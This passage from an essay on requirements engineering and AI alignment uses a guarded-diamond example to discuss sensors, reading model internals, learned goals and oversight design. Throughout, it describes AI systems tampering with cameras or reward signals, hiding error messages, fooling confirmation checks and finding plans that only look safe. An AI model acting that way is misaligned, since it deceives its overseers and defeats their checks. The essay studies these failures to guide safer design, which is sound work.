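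The second result assumes that the training method does not favour any agent over another that performs equally well. Real training methods probably do, and they might favour honest agents. The theorem rules out a guarantee based on behaviour alone, but it does not show that training for honesty usually fails.

### More sensors

A new sensor can turn a hidden fact into a shared one. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune, whose existence and position astronomers inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before Johann Galle observed it through a telescope in 1846. The vault's owner could similarly put a scale under the diamond, measure how well the stone conducts heat, and install a second camera pointed at the first.

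Each instrument would rule out some kinds of theft, and adding instruments is often the best remedy, as it was for the robot hand that only appeared to grasp a ball. But each one also requires the assumption that its readings are right. Christiano and colleagues recommend many independent sensors, but say that the approach working would be "at best an empirical contingency". They also dislike that the owner would need more and more sensors to protect the diamond from the system that guards it.

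Arbital's *Environmental goals*, a page on a website about AI alignment, considers a sensor that detects cheating. In its example, an agent is supposed to put an apricot on a plate, and a person presses a reward button when they see one. During training, a second signal tells the agent whenever it gets the reward without a real apricot. The developers later turn this signal off to see whether the agent has learned, in general, to leave the button alone.

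The page notes that an agent whose abilities keep growing will eventually be able to interfere with the second signal too. In a comment on the page, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that such an agent would have learned to care about apricots, and suggests it might have learned only not to tamper with the button. He would expect better results from an agent that had identified the apricot as its goal if somebody else tampered with the button.

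### Looking inside the machine

Jackson and Zave thought the machine's hidden phenomena were irrelevant to requirements because they matter only to programmers. In a learned system, those phenomena may be useful evidence about the world. The vault's predictor has to predict what the camera will show after a complicated plan. If the plan involves tampering with the camera and the prediction is still right, the predictor's internal calculations presumably represent the tampering somehow. Anyone who could read those calculations would learn about the tampering, which the camera conceals.

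Christiano and colleagues imagine adding a "reporter", a part of the model that uses these calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People would train it on simple cases where they know the answer. This training could produce either of two reporters. A *direct translator* reports what the predictor has computed about the diamond, while a *human simulator* reports what a person would conclude from watching the video. Both give perfect answers in training, but when a plan fools people into thinking the diamond is safe, the human simulator reports that it is safe.

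A harder training set helps. One person could operate the vault and try to fool another, then supply the correct answers. This would penalise a reporter that gave only the answers the person watching would give. But a reporter could still pass by imitating an ideal person who thinks of every trick a human could devise. It would fail only when the system used a trick beyond human understanding, for which nobody could have supplied training examples.

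Reading a machine's internals therefore requires its own assumption, that a signal meaning "the diamond is gone" in cases people understand means the same in cases they do not. Friedl and colleagues avoid part of this problem by assuming that people and the machine divide the world into the same variables, but a very capable model might have no single variable that corresponds to "diamond". The Alignment Research Center's later *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* still aims to separate predictions that the diamond will really stay from predictions that it will only appear to.

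The heart monitor depends on a similar assumption, that a certain level of sound means a stopped heart. Engineers can test it on patients whose condition they know, and researchers can test internal signals in the same way. The assumptions behind the camera and the internal signals are also likely to fail in different circumstances. A perfect fake looks real on camera but does not by itself change what the predictor has calculated, so an owner with both kinds of evidence is probably better off than one with either alone.

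### Intent as something to learn

Designers can instead leave the goal open and have the machine learn it. In an assistance game, which Taylor et al. describe under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a person and a machine work together to achieve what the person values. Only the person knows what that is, so the machine treats the person's behaviour as evidence of it. A vault system that was unsure whether its owner would mind a fake would have a reason to ask before accepting one.

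If a machine learns its goals from people's behavior, designers don't have to write down all of their intent in advance, and the machine is less likely to pursue a badly written goal with complete confidence. But the machine has to interpret what people do. Someone who loses a game of chess may have played badly or lost on purpose. Lang and colleagues cite a result that a machine cannot learn both what people value and how they choose without further assumptions.

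They also show that this kind of ambiguity can remain even with unlimited feedback. Suppose the log shows a successful installation, and raters think there is a 90% chance that the assistant left error messages on and a 10% chance that it hid them. If they value a success at 10 with the messages left on and at 0 with them hidden, the logged success is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9 to them on average. If they instead value these outcomes at 0 and 90, it is still worth 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 90 = 9. Their ratings would be the same, so no number of ratings could show whether they want the assistant to hide errors.

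Feedback is sometimes enough to determine what the raters want. In another example from the same paper, the assistant can produce a long log that the raters would prefer not to read. Their ratings are enough in this case if the machine knows what they believe and the value of a run is the sum of the values of its steps.

### When the machine can make an assumption false

Domain assumptions are supposed to hold whatever the machine does, but even a simple machine can make them less reliable. For example, nurses who trust a buzzer may wander further from the ward. A capable agent could make them much less reliable, because it may change its surroundings or search until it finds a case where an assumption fails.

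Searching for plans that look good can turn up mostly bad ones, even if the agent has no wish to deceive anyone. Suppose the vault's system tries plans at random until one looks good on camera. Against an ordinary thief, one plan in 1,000 protects the diamond and one in 100,000 only makes the camera show it, so about 99% of the plans that look good are good. Against an expert thief, only one plan in 10 million protects the diamond, but one in 100,000 still fools the camera, so about 99% of the plans that look good are bad.

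Whether "if it looks safe, it is safe" is a reasonable assumption also depends on the system's ability. A weak system that could try only 100 plans against the expert would nearly always find none that looked good, and the owner would know there was a problem. A system that tried a million would find, on average, about ten that looked good, and probably all of them would be bad. The assumption was reasonable for the weak system, but the more powerful search made it false without any change to the camera.

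A related problem arises in reactive synthesis, in which a tool builds a program from a set of assumptions about its environment and a set of guarantees it must meet. The usual condition is that the guarantees hold if the assumptions do. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) points out that a program can satisfy this condition by forcing the environment to violate the assumptions. For example, suppose the zoo's turnstile would wreck its own damper if it locked and unlocked fast enough. A tool could then produce a program that wrecks the damper in the first minute. The assumption about the damper would be false, so the program would satisfy the condition no matter how many people entered without paying.

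One remedy is to allow only assumptions that the program cannot falsify, which *Optimal Assumptions for Synthesis* (2016) calls "ensurable". This formalizes Jackson and Zave's rule that W must hold whatever the machine does. *Cooperative Reactive Synthesis* (2015) says the program should also keep working towards its guarantees when an assumption fails, and help the environment satisfy the assumptions.

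Such tools use a complete list of the program's possible outputs and a formal description of their consequences to calculate whether an assumption is ensurable. Nobody has such a list for an agent that can write programs, send emails and spend money.

Arbital's apricot example gives a simple model of how this can go wrong as an agent gains abilities. Each of the agent's actions is a list of numbers, which the developers keep between 0 and 0.5 during training. Within those limits, the reward arrives exactly when there is an apricot on the plate. When the developers remove the limits, larger numbers change parts of the environment that had not changed before, and some of these changes produce the reward more easily than apricots do. The assumption that a reward meant an apricot on the plate was true throughout training but became false once the agent could take a wider range of actions.

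*The Specification Trap* (2025) concludes more broadly that a fixed statement of human values is not enough for an autonomous system that changes the world in which people wrote the statement. But it accepts statements that people keep revising. Engineers already revise requirements after launch, as they did for the spacecraft described earlier. With a fast and capable agent, they would have to notice that a revision was needed before the agent had done much harm.

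### Engineers already depend on assumptions

A sceptic could reply that all engineering depends on domain assumptions and often succeeds anyway. A lift controller cannot confirm from its own inputs that the cable is sound, but people ride in lifts every day. This reply is logically correct. The four steps apply to a turnstile as much as to an AI system, so if they showed that AI can never be reliable, they would show the same about lifts.

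But lifts are reliable for reasons that may not all apply to AI. Engineers can test a cable separately from the controller, and the controller can affect the cable only through a motor of known strength. Cables wear gradually, so regular inspections catch most problems. People also notice when a lift breaks down, whereas the owner of a swapped diamond might not find out for years.

Engineers who design locks and encryption already plan for someone who looks for weaknesses, but the threat does not come from the lock or the encryption itself. In the vault example, the owner relies for protection on the same system whose plans may fool the camera.

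*Agentic Problem Frames* (Park, 2026) turns the sceptic's position into a method for building agents from language models. Park treats the inside of the model as something engineers cannot control and applies Jackson's ideas to the model's surroundings. Each agent gets a written job description that limits what it may do and which systems it may use. After every action, a separate step checks whether the world has changed as intended. For example, an agent that books travel should wait for a confirmation email rather than assume success because the booking system accepted its request. The traveller should also approve the final itinerary.

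Narrow jobs need fewer assumptions, and separate confirmation exposes many ordinary failures. Park's two worked cases, on business travel and industrial equipment, show how to apply the method but do not measure how often the resulting agents fail. The method also depends on what the agent can reach. A confirmation email is good evidence if only the airline can send it, but weaker if the agent can write to the traveller's inbox.

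The sceptic's reply is therefore most convincing for agents with narrow jobs and few powers, whose surroundings people can inspect independently. It weakens as an agent gains ways to affect the evidence about its own work.

### How far a requirement reaches

Designers can decide how much of the world their requirement covers, and this affects how much they have to assume. For the turnstile, Jackson and Zave chose basic events that limited the requirement to people entering the zoo and left the zoo's profits for somebody else to deal with.

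The vault's designers have a similar choice.

| Requirement | What they must assume beyond the record |
|---|---|
| The camera's picture shows a diamond | Nothing |
| The diamond is in the vault | The picture is accurate and the stone is not a fake |
| The owner's wealth is safe | Also, diamonds keep their price |

The first requirement is easy to check, but a fake diamond satisfies it. A narrow requirement is fairly safe for a turnstile because the machine can only lock and unlock a barrier. An agent with many options has more ways to meet the wording of a requirement while defeating its purpose. Taylor et al. quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell's warning that a system optimising some variables will often set the others to extreme values, and the diamond is one of those others if the requirement mentions only the picture.

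A very broad requirement causes a different problem. If human developers recommended selling the zoo's land, the owners could refuse, but an agent told to increase profits and authorized to sign contracts might sell it. Adding a general restriction can also fail. Taylor et al. imagine telling a system to build someone a house with as little effect on the world as possible. Moving in would change the person's life, so the system might score better by building the house and keeping the person out.

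Designers can combine a requirement of moderate reach, such as keeping the diamond in the vault, with limits on how the machine may meet it, such as never touching the camera. An interface-level check can enforce part of the camera rule if the designers know which commands affect the camera.

Jackson and Zave took the environment as fixed, but they accepted that other researchers, including Feather and Fickas, legitimately designed the environment along with the machine. The vault's owner could do the same by putting the camera on a separate circuit that the system cannot reach. The owner could also have a jeweller occasionally open the vault and examine the stone. This would test the assumption about fakes directly, as long as the system could not predict the visits or choose the jeweller.
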